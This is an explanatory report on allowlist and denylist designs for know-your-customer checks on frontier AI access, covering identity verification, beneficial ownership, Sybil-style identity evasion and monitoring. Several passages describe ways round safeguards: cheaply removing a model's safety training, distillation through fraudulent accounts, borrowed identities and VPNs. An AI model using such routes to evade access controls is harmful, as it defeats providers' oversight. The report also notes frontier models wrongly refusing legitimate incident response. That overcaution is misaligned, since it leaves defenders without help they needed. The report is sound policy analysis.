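# Allowlists and denylists for know-your-customer controls on frontier AI access

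## Access to frontier models and the customer check

The companies that run frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, choose who may use them. To learn about the people who ask for access, such a company (the provider) uses a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term taken from banking. The provider establishes who a customer is, confirms it, judges the risk and monitors the account afterwards. It also needs a rule for deciding, from what it learns, whether to grant access. The two basic designs are an allowlist, where the provider admits only the customers on a list, and a denylist, where it admits everyone except the customers on a list.

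An allowlist shuts out legitimate users until the provider approves them, while a denylist admits any misuser the provider hasn't yet identified. How often these errors occur depends a good deal on how much the provider can know about its users.

### Hosted models and open weights

Most people use frontier models through an app, such as a chatbot on a phone, and have an account with the model's provider. Software developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model and receive answers. Many companies buy access to the same models through a cloud platform, a firm such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) that rents out computing. Many people also use a frontier model they did not choose, inside a product that another company has built on the API, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service chat window.

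In all four cases the model stays on computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls. The user sends a request and gets an answer, but never holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that the model uses to produce the answer. The provider can therefore refuse service, and can close a customer's account the same day it learns something alarming about them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and reuse. For customer checks, the only boundary that matters is the point at which people can download the weights, because nobody can recall the copies after that. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, but a determined one will find a copy that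 somebody stored or reposted. People can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. In an experiment cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

A customer list therefore works only on hosted models, and it is useful only to the extent that they are ahead of models anyone can download. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put that lead at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If the lead stays that short, refusing a capable and patient customer only delays them by months, though that delay may matter a great deal when the capability is new and defenders are still patching their systems.

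Legitimate users also turn to open-weight models. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was investigating an AI agent's intrusion into its systems. Its responders first gave the evidence to frontier models behind commercial APIs, but the models refused because their safeguards treated real attack commands and exploit code as offensive material. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the team finished the analysis on GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. The refusals came from content filters rather than a customer list, but any access control can wrongly block legitimate users, and attackers could also use an open-weight model to get around it.

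### The chain from provider to end user

A customer check covers only the person or organisation that holds the account, known as the direct customer. The end user, who writes the requests and uses the answers, may have no account with the provider. Between them there may be one or more intermediaries that pass access on to others. These can be cloud platforms, resellers, companies that include access in a product they sell, or unauthorised proxies. The direct customer and the end user are usually the same person in the provider's own app, but they can be three companies apart in a product that runs on a cloud platform.

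A model's developer may see little of this when another company sells the access, as on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS sells access to models from many developers. After Anthropic delivers a Claude model, AWS copies the software into accounts that only AWS operates. According to AWS's *Data protection*, model providers cannot get into those accounts, the logs, or customers' prompts and completions. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported a change for a new model in June 2026. Customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. AWS has since turned that data-sharing setting into a legacy option with no effect of its own. Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, none of the content goes to Anthropic. AWS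 keeps Fable traffic for up to 30 days and may review it, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access.

An insurance clerk might use an assistant that a software firm has built on Fable 5 through Bedrock. The software firm knows the insurer and perhaps the clerk. AWS knows the software firm and can read the traffic. Anthropic, which provides the model, sees none of the traffic. It may learn the names of some customers, because AWS decides requests for exemption from retention in coordination with the model's provider, but it depends on AWS for information about everyone else's conduct.

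A provider that sells its API directly sees the traffic but may not know who the end users are. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a string that stands for one end user, and that they scramble the username or email address first so that OpenAI receives nothing identifying. *User tracking* describes a similar arrangement at OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers' models and accepts a pseudonym as the label for an end user.

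Such labels let a provider single out one abuser without learning the abuser's identity. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation that sends no identifiers can temporarily lose access for all its staff and customers if some of its traffic looks suspicious. OpenAI leaves it to developers to find out who their end users are. It advises that people should generally have to register and log in, and that asking for a credit card or ID card lowers the risk further. The quality of the check on an end user therefore often depends on a company that the provider did not choose for its skill at checking.

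### The bank's check and how it came to AI

To hinder money laundering and terrorist financing, many countries require banks to vet customers and report suspicious transactions. The customer check has four steps.

1. **Identify.** The bank takes the customer's particulars. For a company these include the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.
2. **Verify.** It compares those particulars with documents or official registers, since a name that a customer typed into a form proves nothing.
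3. **Rate the risk.** It asks what the account is for and draws up a profile of the activity to expect. A customer with a higher rating gets a closer look.
4. **Monitor.** It compares what happens in the account with the profile, reports what looks suspicious and keeps the customer's details up to date.

The US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, describes the same work but divides it a little differently. Its *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) treats identifying and verifying the customer as one element and doing the same for the customer's owners as another. The last two steps depend on each other. A payment of $9,000 is odd for a student but normal for a builder's merchant, and the bank can tell the difference only if it asked what the customer does at the start.

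In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government extend know-your-customer (KYC) rules to AI. Microsoft had already suggested something similar. Their proposal focused on model training. Companies that rent out AI chips would have to run KYC checks on any customer who bought enough computing to build a frontier model. They would have to identify the customer's beneficial owners (anyone with substantial control or at least 25 percent ownership), ask in outline what the computing was for, and report high-risk cases to the government.

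Customer checks suited rented computing for much the same reason that they suit hosted models, which is that the provider can cut off access. In a December 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) wrote that a seller can't monitor or stop the use of a chip once it has left the country, whereas a cloud company can cut off a rented chip at any moment. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so the proposed threshold for checks would have covered only a handful of projects. The checks would also have been fairly unintrusive, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and could add up a customer's computing without looking at any data. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes a related rule for cloud companies that the Commerce Department proposed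 in January 2024.

Egan and Heim explicitly excluded the running of finished models, but by 2026 AI companies were checking the customers who used them. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported Anthropic's notice that it might ask some users with flagged accounts for a selfie and either a passport or a driving licence. OpenAI was reviewing applicants before giving them access to its strongest cyber models.

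Extending customer checks from people who train frontier models to people who use them made the checks much broader and more intrusive. Users vastly outnumber developers, and counting chip-hours does little to identify dangerous requests, which can be short and use little computing power. A person or program has to read a request to judge it, which is why AWS now stores Fable prompts that it would once have discarded.

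Banking shows the risk of having rules without enforcing them. Egan and Heim write that from 1972 to 1985 US regulators did not enforce the reporting duty and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. They also cite an estimate that compliance cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

A different objection to the banking analogy is that AI use has no equally clear threshold for checks. US banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, and everyone can tell whether a transaction exceeds that amount. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, which opposes broad KYC mandates for AI, doubts that regulators or AI companies could draw such a line between risky and routine cyber work. It expects officials to err on the side of checking too much, and some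 firms to give up security work rather than submit to checks. It accepts, however, that checks may make sense for early access to the newest systems in critical areas. The doubt about the line seems well founded, at least for now, since OpenAI warns that its automated cyber safeguards are still being calibrated and may occasionally flag legitimate research or defence. But this is a stronger argument against checks that depend on sorting requests than against asking who a customer is.

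### What providers want to prevent

The questions a provider should ask customers depend on which risks it wants to prevent. Access controls have three main targets: dangerous use, especially in cyber attacks and biology; use by rival states; and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

To screen for dangerous use, a provider has to find out the customer's purpose and whether anyone has authorised it. An identity check can't establish either. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems and find weak points, sends a model much the same requests as a criminal hacker, and both may hold valid passports. Hugging Face's responders were in the same position as the tester. OpenAI therefore ties approval to the work as well as the person. It says that each approval under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme covers a particular person or service,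 in a particular organisation and project, for a particular model, and that access to the specialist models needs a separate decision. OpenAI's *Safety checks* refers customers who need a less restricted service for beneficial work in the life sciences to a special access programme with its own criteria.

A government that wants to deny a rival state's armed forces the use of a model will object even if they need it for logistics, so the customer's purpose hardly matters. The provider has to find out who owns and controls the customer, and where it is. Most of the signs of high risk that Egan and Heim listed for cloud companies are of this kind: owners or directors with significant ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and internet addresses in that country. Much of the evidence is in company registers, which a provider can check before it opens an account, but it goes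 out of date when companies change owners.

Distillation is harder to screen for. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor that does it without permission gets some of what the original developer spent heavily to build for the price of an account. Any single request may look like a normal question, so the provider needs to know where the answers will go and whether accounts that look separate belong to one customer. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If these figures are right, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which would be unremarkable for a busy programmer.

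Anthropic says the campaigns also violated its regional restrictions, so a truthful answer about ownership or location should have been enough to keep the laboratories out. But the laboratories used fraudulent accounts, so truthful answers could not be expected. Once the accounts were open, only monitoring, the fourth step of the check, could still catch them.

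## What an allowlist and a denylist are

A provider with an allowlist refuses access to anyone not on the list, while a provider with a denylist grants it to anyone not on the list. The designs differ only in this default, whatever the length of the list. A provider that has approved a million customers still runs an allowlist if the next applicant has to wait for approval. Older documents call these whitelists and blacklists, and eSecurity Planet's *Whitelisting vs Blacklisting* treats the two pairs of terms as equivalent.

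### Why security engineers refuse by default

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sets out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965, and give two main reasons for it. First, the designers of a large system will not think properly about everything in it, so it is safer if whatever they overlook is inaccessible by default. Second, a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, which somebody soon notices, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to admit people who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

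Saltzer and Schroeder's point that wrongful refusals are noticed quickly applies only partly to AI providers, because it relies on refused people complaining. An employee who can't open a file at work will call the IT department, but a student who can't get an account with an AI provider may use another model, and the provider never learns of its mistake. Their point that wrongful admissions can go unnoticed applies better, since a misuser admitted by mistake has every reason to keep quiet. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

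Forty years later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied the same default to software in its *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015). The guide contrasts allowlists, which run only software known to be good, with antivirus programs, which block software known to be bad and run everything else. According to the guide, allowlists can be significantly more effective against unknown malware. This matters because attackers increasingly tailor their programs to the target, and a denylist can't contain a program that nobody has seen before.

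Even so, they strongly recommend allowlists only where the risk is high enough that security outweighs convenience. They advise ordinary managed offices to weigh the drawbacks first, and they consider allowlists generally infeasible on home and small-office machines that nobody manages centrally. An allowlist also needs dedicated staff. A security patch can make a legitimate program look unknown, and the program then won't run until someone updates the list. AI providers would likewise have to update their lists as customers change jobs, owners and projects.

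NIST advises organisations to run an allowlist in monitoring mode before enforcing it, so that every program still runs but the software records those not on the list. This would suit AI providers well, because a provider could test a list on its existing customers and count the legitimate ones it would refuse. The count would not include people who never apply because they expect a refusal.

### The default, the thing listed and the test

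People who call for an allowlist usually mean more than refusing access by default. They may be picturing a list of companies that a government has reviewed, which combines a default (refuse), a thing listed (companies) and a test for getting on the list (the review). A provider can change any one of these without changing the others. The table gives an allowlist and a denylist for each thing a provider might list.

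| Thing listed | Example of an allowlist | Example of a denylist |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Only named researchers may log in | Anyone may log in except people the provider has banned |
| Organisation | Only approved companies may buy access | Any company may buy access except those on a sanctions list |
| Owner | Only companies with owners the provider has cleared | Any company except those that a refused party owns |
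| Country | Only customers in supported countries | Customers anywhere except in embargoed countries |
| Purpose | Only authorised defensive security work | Any work except weapons development |
| Capability | Only the functions the provider has switched on for that account | Every function except those it has switched off |

A provider can use several of these at once. It might offer its ordinary models to all but the organisations on a denylist, and restrict a specialist cyber model to named people on approved projects.

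Choosing what to list largely means trading precision against upkeep. Sedgewick and colleagues describe this trade-off for software. An organisation can allow everything in a certain folder, which takes little work, but any malicious file that lands in the folder will also run. It can allow everything from a certain publisher and update the list mainly when it needs to add a new publisher, but it then trusts all of that publisher's programs, including old versions with known weaknesses. Or it can allow individual files by their cryptographic hash, a value computed from the file's contents, which is exact but changes with every patch. Lists of countries, organisations and people involve roughly the same trade-off, except that a provider can't compute anything like a hash from a person at the other end of an internet connection, so even its most precise list depends on documents.

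The default also matters more for companies and people than for countries. A provider can consider every country, so a list of the countries it serves would have the same effect as a list of those it doesn't. Nobody can list every company or person, though. Most will be unknown to the provider, so the default will determine whether they get access.

To get on an allowlist, an applicant might need a passport, a government's nomination or proof that a client has authorised the work. Adding someone to a denylist might require evidence of past misuse, as in Sedgewick and colleagues' definition of a blacklist, which covers entities "previously determined to be associated with malicious activity". But a government that bars all companies from a rival state is also using a denylist, even though most of those companies will have done nothing wrong.

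### Registration and approval

A "registered-customer allowlist" could mean either of two policies. Under registration, the provider admits anyone who proves who they are. Under approval, someone must also judge that the customer or the purpose is acceptable. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary makes much the same distinction between authenticating, which means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising, which means granting access. Under registration, authentication is enough for authorisation. Approval is closer to what they call a "prescript", a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives someone the chance to judge whether they need it.

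Registration admits a fraudster with a valid passport and a clean record as readily as it admits a nurse. It keeps out people who lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over, including some with good reasons, such as whistleblowers and political dissidents. Approval might stop the fraudster if the reviewer asks the right questions, but it also makes the nurse wait for a review and shuts her out if the reviewer misjudges her application.

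Registration is formally an allowlist, because applicants get no access until they prove who they are. In practice it works much more like a denylist in which every user is identified, since the provider doesn't judge applicants at the start and removes people later. If a provider says that a model is behind an allowlist but has never turned down a properly identified applicant, it is probably only registering them.

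### Hard cases

**A list of supported countries** is an allowlist of places, not people. The provider refuses users in any country it hasn't considered, but admits people in supported countries without knowing anything else about them. The list resembles the allowed folder in the NIST guide. Sedgewick and colleagues write that a folder is a stronger basis for a list if only authorised administrators can put files in it, but an AI provider can't control who enters a country.

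Anthropic's possible ID check on flagged accounts is an identity check triggered only by suspicion. Until something raises a flag, the provider runs a denylist and lets strangers in. If it suspends a flagged account until the holder produces a document, it has switched to registration for that person. The NIST guide calls the intermediate group a "graylist", meaning things that nobody has yet established as harmless or malicious. A careful misuser may never raise a flag, and one who does can abandon the account and open another unless new accounts also require identification.

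A provider can put companies on its allowlist without checking their staff, leaving each company's managers to decide who uses the model. Saltzer and Schroeder call an account that several people share a "protection group" and treat the account as the unit of accountability. The provider can hold the company responsible but may be unable to tell which employee sent a request. By approving the company, the provider trusts its hiring and internal controls, much as someone who trusts a software publisher trusts everything it releases.

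A list that bars all foreign nationals is worded as a denylist, because it names the people who may not have access and leaves everyone else alone. Yet the provider can't apply it to a stranger without learning the stranger's nationality. If the provider refuses everyone who hasn't proved their citizenship, it is running an allowlist, but if it admits everyone it doesn't know to be foreign, foreigners can get in by not disclosing their nationality. In June 2026, the US government imposed such a bar on two Anthropic models. According to Fortune (2026), it covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) noted that the company did not try to sort customers by nationality.

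### The argument from cheap identities

A denylist works only if the people on it can't come back as newcomers. The argument that they can has four premises.

1. A provider compares its list with the identity that a customer presents, and can't see directly who is behind it.
2. A refused party can get a new identity for less than the access is worth to it.
3. The provider can't distinguish the new identity from that of a genuine newcomer.
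4. Under a denylist, the provider admits newcomers.

If all four are true, the denylist stops only refused parties that don't want access much. A denylist admits newcomers by definition, and few people would dispute that an online service sees only the identity it receives. The argument therefore depends on how much a new identity costs and whether the provider can recognise its owner. If Anthropic is right about the fraudulent accounts behind the distillation campaigns, well-funded companies could afford new identities.

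In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyze how easily replaced identities affect a community of strangers. They retell a newspaper story about a woman who joined an online support group and pretended to have an eating disorder. When the members discovered she was lying, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banned her, she joined another.

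The model has many players, who meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After every round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the past actions taken under an identifier, but not who is using it.

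When players can't change their identifiers, they can keep cooperation going by defecting for one round against anyone who has just cheated. A cheat gains 1 and, if still in the game, loses 2 in the next round. When new identifiers are free, the cheat comes back as a newcomer and escapes the punishment. The players can prevent this by making newcomers pay their dues, which means that established players often defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway. Starting again then costs more than cheating gains. But honest newcomers pay too, and in a large population where mistakes are rare the average payoff per round falls from 1 to

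V = 1 − α / (2 − α).

If a tenth of the players leave after each round, V is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that, for α below 0.3, no stable set of strategies does significantly better once players sometimes make mistakes or a few are malicious. They see distrust of newcomers as an inherent drawback of letting people change identity easily.

An AI provider with a denylist and free accounts has a similar choice. It can give strangers full access and put up with returning misusers, or it can treat strangers worse, for instance by keeping their usage limits low for the first few weeks. The 5 percent loss doesn't apply here, because the model is about equals who punish one another, whereas a provider can close an account. Treating strangers worse also deters only people who expect to cheat repeatedly. A misuser who needs a single answer was probably never on the denylist, so how easily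 people can create new identities doesn't matter in that case.

Friedman and Resnick show why charging for accounts may fail to deter cheating when some players are much richer than others. In their example, players stay for ten rounds on average, and a unit of money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. A wealthy player gains 1 by cheating and has a 90 percent chance of staying on and paying the fee again. To deter that player, the fee must be at least 1 / (0.9 × 0.01), or about 111. A poor player can expect at most 10 from the whole game, so won't join at that price. Similarly, a fee for AI access would presumably drive away students long before it was high enough to affect a state-backed laboratory.

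In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a peer-to-peer network, in which computers deal with one another directly, could make extra identities difficult to obtain without a trusted authority. Such a network might require each newcomer to complete a task that uses computing power, but he proved that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can then pass as at least ρ members. Unless the network tests everyone at the same moment, one party can pass as any number of members by using the same computer for one test after another. People open accounts with AI providers at different times, so a puzzle at sign-up could slow down someone collecting accounts but couldn't limit how many they opened. Requiring personal recommendations doesn't solve the problem either, because if a newcomer needs q existing members to vouch for them, q dishonest members can vouch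 for any number of invented people.

Douceur's solution is a trusted authority that ties each identity to one party. An AI provider can use one because it controls its sign-up page and can ask for government-issued documents. His result is therefore compatible with an effective denylist, provided that registration comes first. He also warns against relying on an authority without realising it. One storage system he discusses identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and a change to how those addresses work, proposed for unrelated reasons, would have undermined it. A provider that judges a customer's country by internet address runs a similar risk.

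A provider can register users without learning their names. Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks a person's real identity, confirms that they haven't had an identifier before, and cryptographically signs a new pseudonym without seeing it, much like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The person can then use the pseudonym without revealing who they are, but can't get another after a ban. Each pseudonym is valid in one "arena", and someone has to decide what the arena covers. If it covered every AI provider, providers could share bans, but they could also share records of everything else a person had done under that pseudonym.

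A refused company's owners can also try to get around the refusal by founding another company with genuine papers. Ownership rules are meant to prevent this by extending a refusal to companies that a refused party owns.

### Borrowed identities and the allowlist

Identity checks don't help much if a misuser can buy or borrow a real person's identity, and this also weakens an allowlist. Friedman and Resnick acknowledged that someone could collect several once-in-a-lifetime identifiers by using other people's identities, but they expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs once a robust system of cryptographic identities existed. This seems optimistic for AI accounts, since lending your name for a chatbot account probably feels much less risky than lending it for a bank loan.

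*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for a trusted authority to make sure that each party gets only one identity. In practice this takes a manual or in-person process, which can be expensive and slow in a large system. The authority must also discover and revoke lost or stolen identities. A provider that checks a customer's passport only at sign-up does nothing about a later theft.

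How much using another person's identity weakens an allowlist depends on whether the list uses registration or approval. Under registration, almost any adult's identity works, so the allowlist is no harder to get past than a denylist with the same identity check. Under approval, the misuser needs the identity of someone who is already on the list or could pass the review. There are far fewer such people, and they would put their own access at risk by lending their names. Once the provider discovers the deception and closes the account, the misuser has to find another such person.

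However, an approved identity is more valuable to a thief because whoever uses it inherits the reviewer's trust. If a company is approved without checks on its 10,000 employees, a misuser can also approach any of them for access. Approval adds protection largely because few identities are worth borrowing, so that protection weakens as the provider approves more customers.

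## How providers verify customers and enforce a refusal

Suppose a penetration tester runs a security firm with five employees and wants a frontier model to help her attack clients' systems with their permission. She opens an ordinary account, verifies herself and her firm, and applies for cyber capabilities that the provider withholds from most users. These steps take her through nearly every check that AI companies now use, but the provider still won't know several things about her that an allowlist or denylist might depend on.

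In April 2025 Google DeepMind proposed a fuller check, an access review for models with dual-use capabilities, which can help attackers as well as defenders. The developer would decide which uses to permit by weighing the likely threats against the benefits. Applicants would then submit a statement of intended use, much as scientists submit protocols for risky research to a review body at their university. To vet the applicants themselves, the developer could ask for government ID, look for their names in news reports and on lists of known terrorists, and screen their past queries for signs that they might undermine the safeguards. Higher-risk customers, such as those with ties to high-risk countries, could get the deeper check that banks use, which may include a full list of a company's beneficial owners. After granting access, the developer would keep checking that customers' queries match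 their stated purpose.

AI companies now do much of this, but piecemeal, and they apply the more demanding checks to a minority of customers.

### Location, payment and age

When the tester opens her account, the provider sees her internet address, which indicates roughly where her connection comes from. The address is weak evidence of her location because a virtual private network (VPN) makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Google DeepMind accepted that a provider might have to prohibit VPNs before it could trust the address. Even an accurate address doesn't show nationality, so the provider can't use it to distinguish a Brazilian in Berlin from a German there.

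If a user subscribes, the provider also sees a payment card. A bank has accepted the cardholder as a customer, so the provider benefits a little from the bank's check without seeing it. But the provider can't tell whether the cardholder writes the requests, and a firm may pay for all its staff with one card.

Google ties some of its checks to age and payment. AI Studio, its website for developers who use Gemini models, is open only to adults in certain regions. In *AI Studio redirects me to "Available regions for Google AI Studio"*, a post on Google's forum, terenceira complained that proving their age would take an ID or a credit card, and refused to supply either. In *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*, another developer, Prepmind_AI, reported losing access on the day of a launch. According to a reply on the forum, nobody can spend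 prepaid credits on the API while Google is verifying the identity behind the billing account. That check applies to the payer, who may not be the person using the model.

Google has also been replacing the keys that developers' programs send with each request. A standard Gemini key identifies a project for billing but not who is calling, according to DoiT, a cloud consultancy. Google scheduled the end of standard keys for September 2026. Each new key belongs to a "service account", an identity for a piece of software, so Google can tell which program sent a request but not who was using the program.

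### The document and the face

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that wanted to use its advanced models through the API. The check required a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, no longer mention the 90-day limit. A person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access for anyone who tries to verify more.

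The tester has to photograph the original document, and OpenAI may ask for a selfie to compare with it. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residence permits and work permits, but not photocopies, screenshots or digital licences.

Anthropic began verifying the identity of some Claude users in April 2026. It initially said the checks applied to a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* now extends the checks to businesses, though still only for "a few use cases". Anthropic may ask for verification when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, or during what it calls routine integrity checks. Persona, an outside firm, collects the identity document and live selfie, and also handles the identity check for OpenAI's cyber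 programme.

If the tester passes, the provider has good evidence that the document is genuine and belongs to her. The provider still doesn't know whether she'll be the one using the model.

OpenAI's limit of one verification per person makes extra accounts scarce, which a selfie alone can't do. It roughly does the job of Douceur's trusted authority, which had to tie each identity to one party. The limit also restricts people who have good reason to want two accounts. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer had verified a personal account first and then couldn't verify the business account, which mattered more. Under the old rule, the advice was to use an ID that hadn't verified another organisation or wait 90 days. A colleague's passport would solve the problem for a firm with several employees, but not for a sole trader.

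### The company and its owners

To verify a business, OpenAI asks for the firm's legal name, its address, information about its activities or intended use and, if needed, a tax or registration number. The tester may also have to show that she is authorised to act for the firm. OpenAI may check her answers against official registers and tax records, and run what it calls compliance or risk screening. Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address, a registration number and the representative's ID.

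These checks can establish that the firm exists and that the tester is authorized to represent it. Neither company lists the firm's beneficial owners among its published requirements. OpenAI's screening may identify some of them, but a company register often gives only the next company up the ownership chain, which may be registered abroad. Screening can also flag an innocent person who shares a listed name, and it will miss a firm founded last month. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, reported that OpenAI was tightening its restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. Poor ownership information would limit how well such restrictions work.

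The published requirements also don't cover the tester's five employees. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders early access to strong models, suggests stricter checks. A developer, or a third party acting for it, would assess an applicant's security practices and internal controls as well as its legal status, and might run background checks on the people who would use the model. For higher-risk models, the developer might allow access only from secured terminals inside controlled facilities. That could stop an approved firm from sharing its access with others, but a small consultancy that works at its clients' offices would be unlikely to accept the restriction.

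### The declared purpose

The tester now applies to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, since renamed Daybreak. OpenAI may ask about her firm's security skills, the defensive work she plans and the account she'll use. It considers her intended use, her identity and the risk together.

A provider can test a declared purpose by comparing it with the applicant's ordinary business. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this cross-check as the main tool for screening buyers of restricted chips before a sale. The check would flag a dental practice that asked for help writing exploits. A legitimate security tester would pass, but so would a criminal who had set up a plausible security firm.

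Her work would be a crime without each client's permission. OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test only systems that they own or have explicit authorisation to test. But the information it says it may ask applicants for doesn't specifically include clients' written permission. Each job also needs its own permission, so a review when she applies can't cover clients she signs up later.

OpenAI fills part of this gap by contract, using participant terms that appear in English in *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of its application page. The customer warrants that its answers are true and must tell OpenAI about any material change. A false or outdated answer is a material breach. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that violates the terms. An established firm with assets and a reputation has reason to take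 these terms seriously, but they will do little to deter someone who applied under false pretences and expects to disappear. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI writes that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work together with its other safeguards.

### The login

Once OpenAI has approved the tester, attackers have a reason to steal her account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes identity proofing, which connects a real person to the account when she applies, from a passkey, which protects the account each time she logs in. A passkey is a cryptographic credential that replaces a password. OpenAI requires individual members to keep theirs on a physical security key, which makes the passkey much harder to copy or to steal with a fake login page.

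OpenAI changed its timetable for requiring stronger login security more than once. It first announced that individuals using its most permissive cyber models would have to turn on Advanced Account Security, its stricter login setting, from 1 June 2026. By July it had set 1 September as the date for hardware-backed passkeys. It still gave that date in August, but later allowed existing members until 1 October. When OpenAI announced the June date, it let organisations attest instead that their own staff login resists phishing, which leaves OpenAI relying on the customer's word.

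The physical key shows that whoever logs in has the key and can unlock the account, but not that this person is the tester, who might lend the key to a colleague. For GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialist models, OpenAI also requires API requests to come from an internet address on an allowlist. This would hinder an outsider who had stolen a credential, but not a colleague in the same office.

Stricter logins also lock out legitimate members. Under OpenAI's rules, a member who has lost her keys can start recovery with a saved recovery key and must then wait 48 hours. If she has lost every login method and her recovery keys, she may never get the account back. Advanced Account Security isn't available on accounts that an enterprise manages. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April 2026 reported that a work account was ineligible for this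 reason. Support suggested using a personal address, but OpenAI refused the new account even though its owner had passed Persona's check.

### Monitoring and suspension

The steps so far all happen before the tester sends a request. Monitoring what she does after that is the provider's only chance to notice that an approved customer has lied or changed.

Google DeepMind's proposal describes how to do this at an affordable cost. A small, cheap classifier looks at every request and passes the uncertain cases to a larger model, and people can look at some of what remains. The cheapest classifiers, called probes, read the model's internal activity while it processes the request, so they add little delay. The provider can also look beyond the text for the signs that banks use:

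- connections from sanctioned or high-risk countries
- much more use than the customer said to expect
- a change in who owns the account.

If a monitor detects misuse, the provider can end the conversation, insert an instruction to refuse, or switch the user to a weaker model. Google DeepMind notes that switching might let the provider keep observing how the misuser works, provided that the weaker model can't be used for large-scale harm and the misuser doesn't react to the switch.

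OpenAI's systems may block a cyber request, slow it down or send it to a fallback model, even for customers in the Daybreak programme. Monitoring gives OpenAI a record of what an account asked for, but a security tester's requests look like an attacker's, so strict monitoring will often interrupt her work. If OpenAI relaxes the monitoring because it has approved her, it relies more heavily on the checks it made when she applied.

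Refusals can also vary in severity. If the tester turns off the required login setting, she can lose her cyber approval but keep ChatGPT and her old conversations. To regain the approval, she has to fix the setting, verify her identity again and go through another review. For anything more serious, the participant terms let OpenAI suspend or end her cyber access at its sole discretion, without a refund, or demand more documents before letting her continue.

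How long a suspension lasts in practice depends on whether the provider attaches it to a project, an account or a verified person. In *Request for manual review*, a Google developer described getting a "restricted" notice on a Gemini project after passing phone and age checks. A new project under the same account was restricted immediately. If the report is accurate, Google had probably attached the restriction to the account rather than the project. A ban on a verified person should be even harder to evade, because the provider would see the same passport when verifying a new account.

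### Appeals

Anthropic lets a user try the identity check several times and then contact the company through a form. A user who thinks Anthropic wrongly banned them can appeal, and the company's safeguards team investigates.

OpenAI offers less recourse. Its staff can't override the result of an organisation's verification and won't give details of the decision. A customer who fails keeps their existing access but may try again only if the notice allows it. OpenAI also writes in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, which covers users more generally, that it can't make exceptions to the process.

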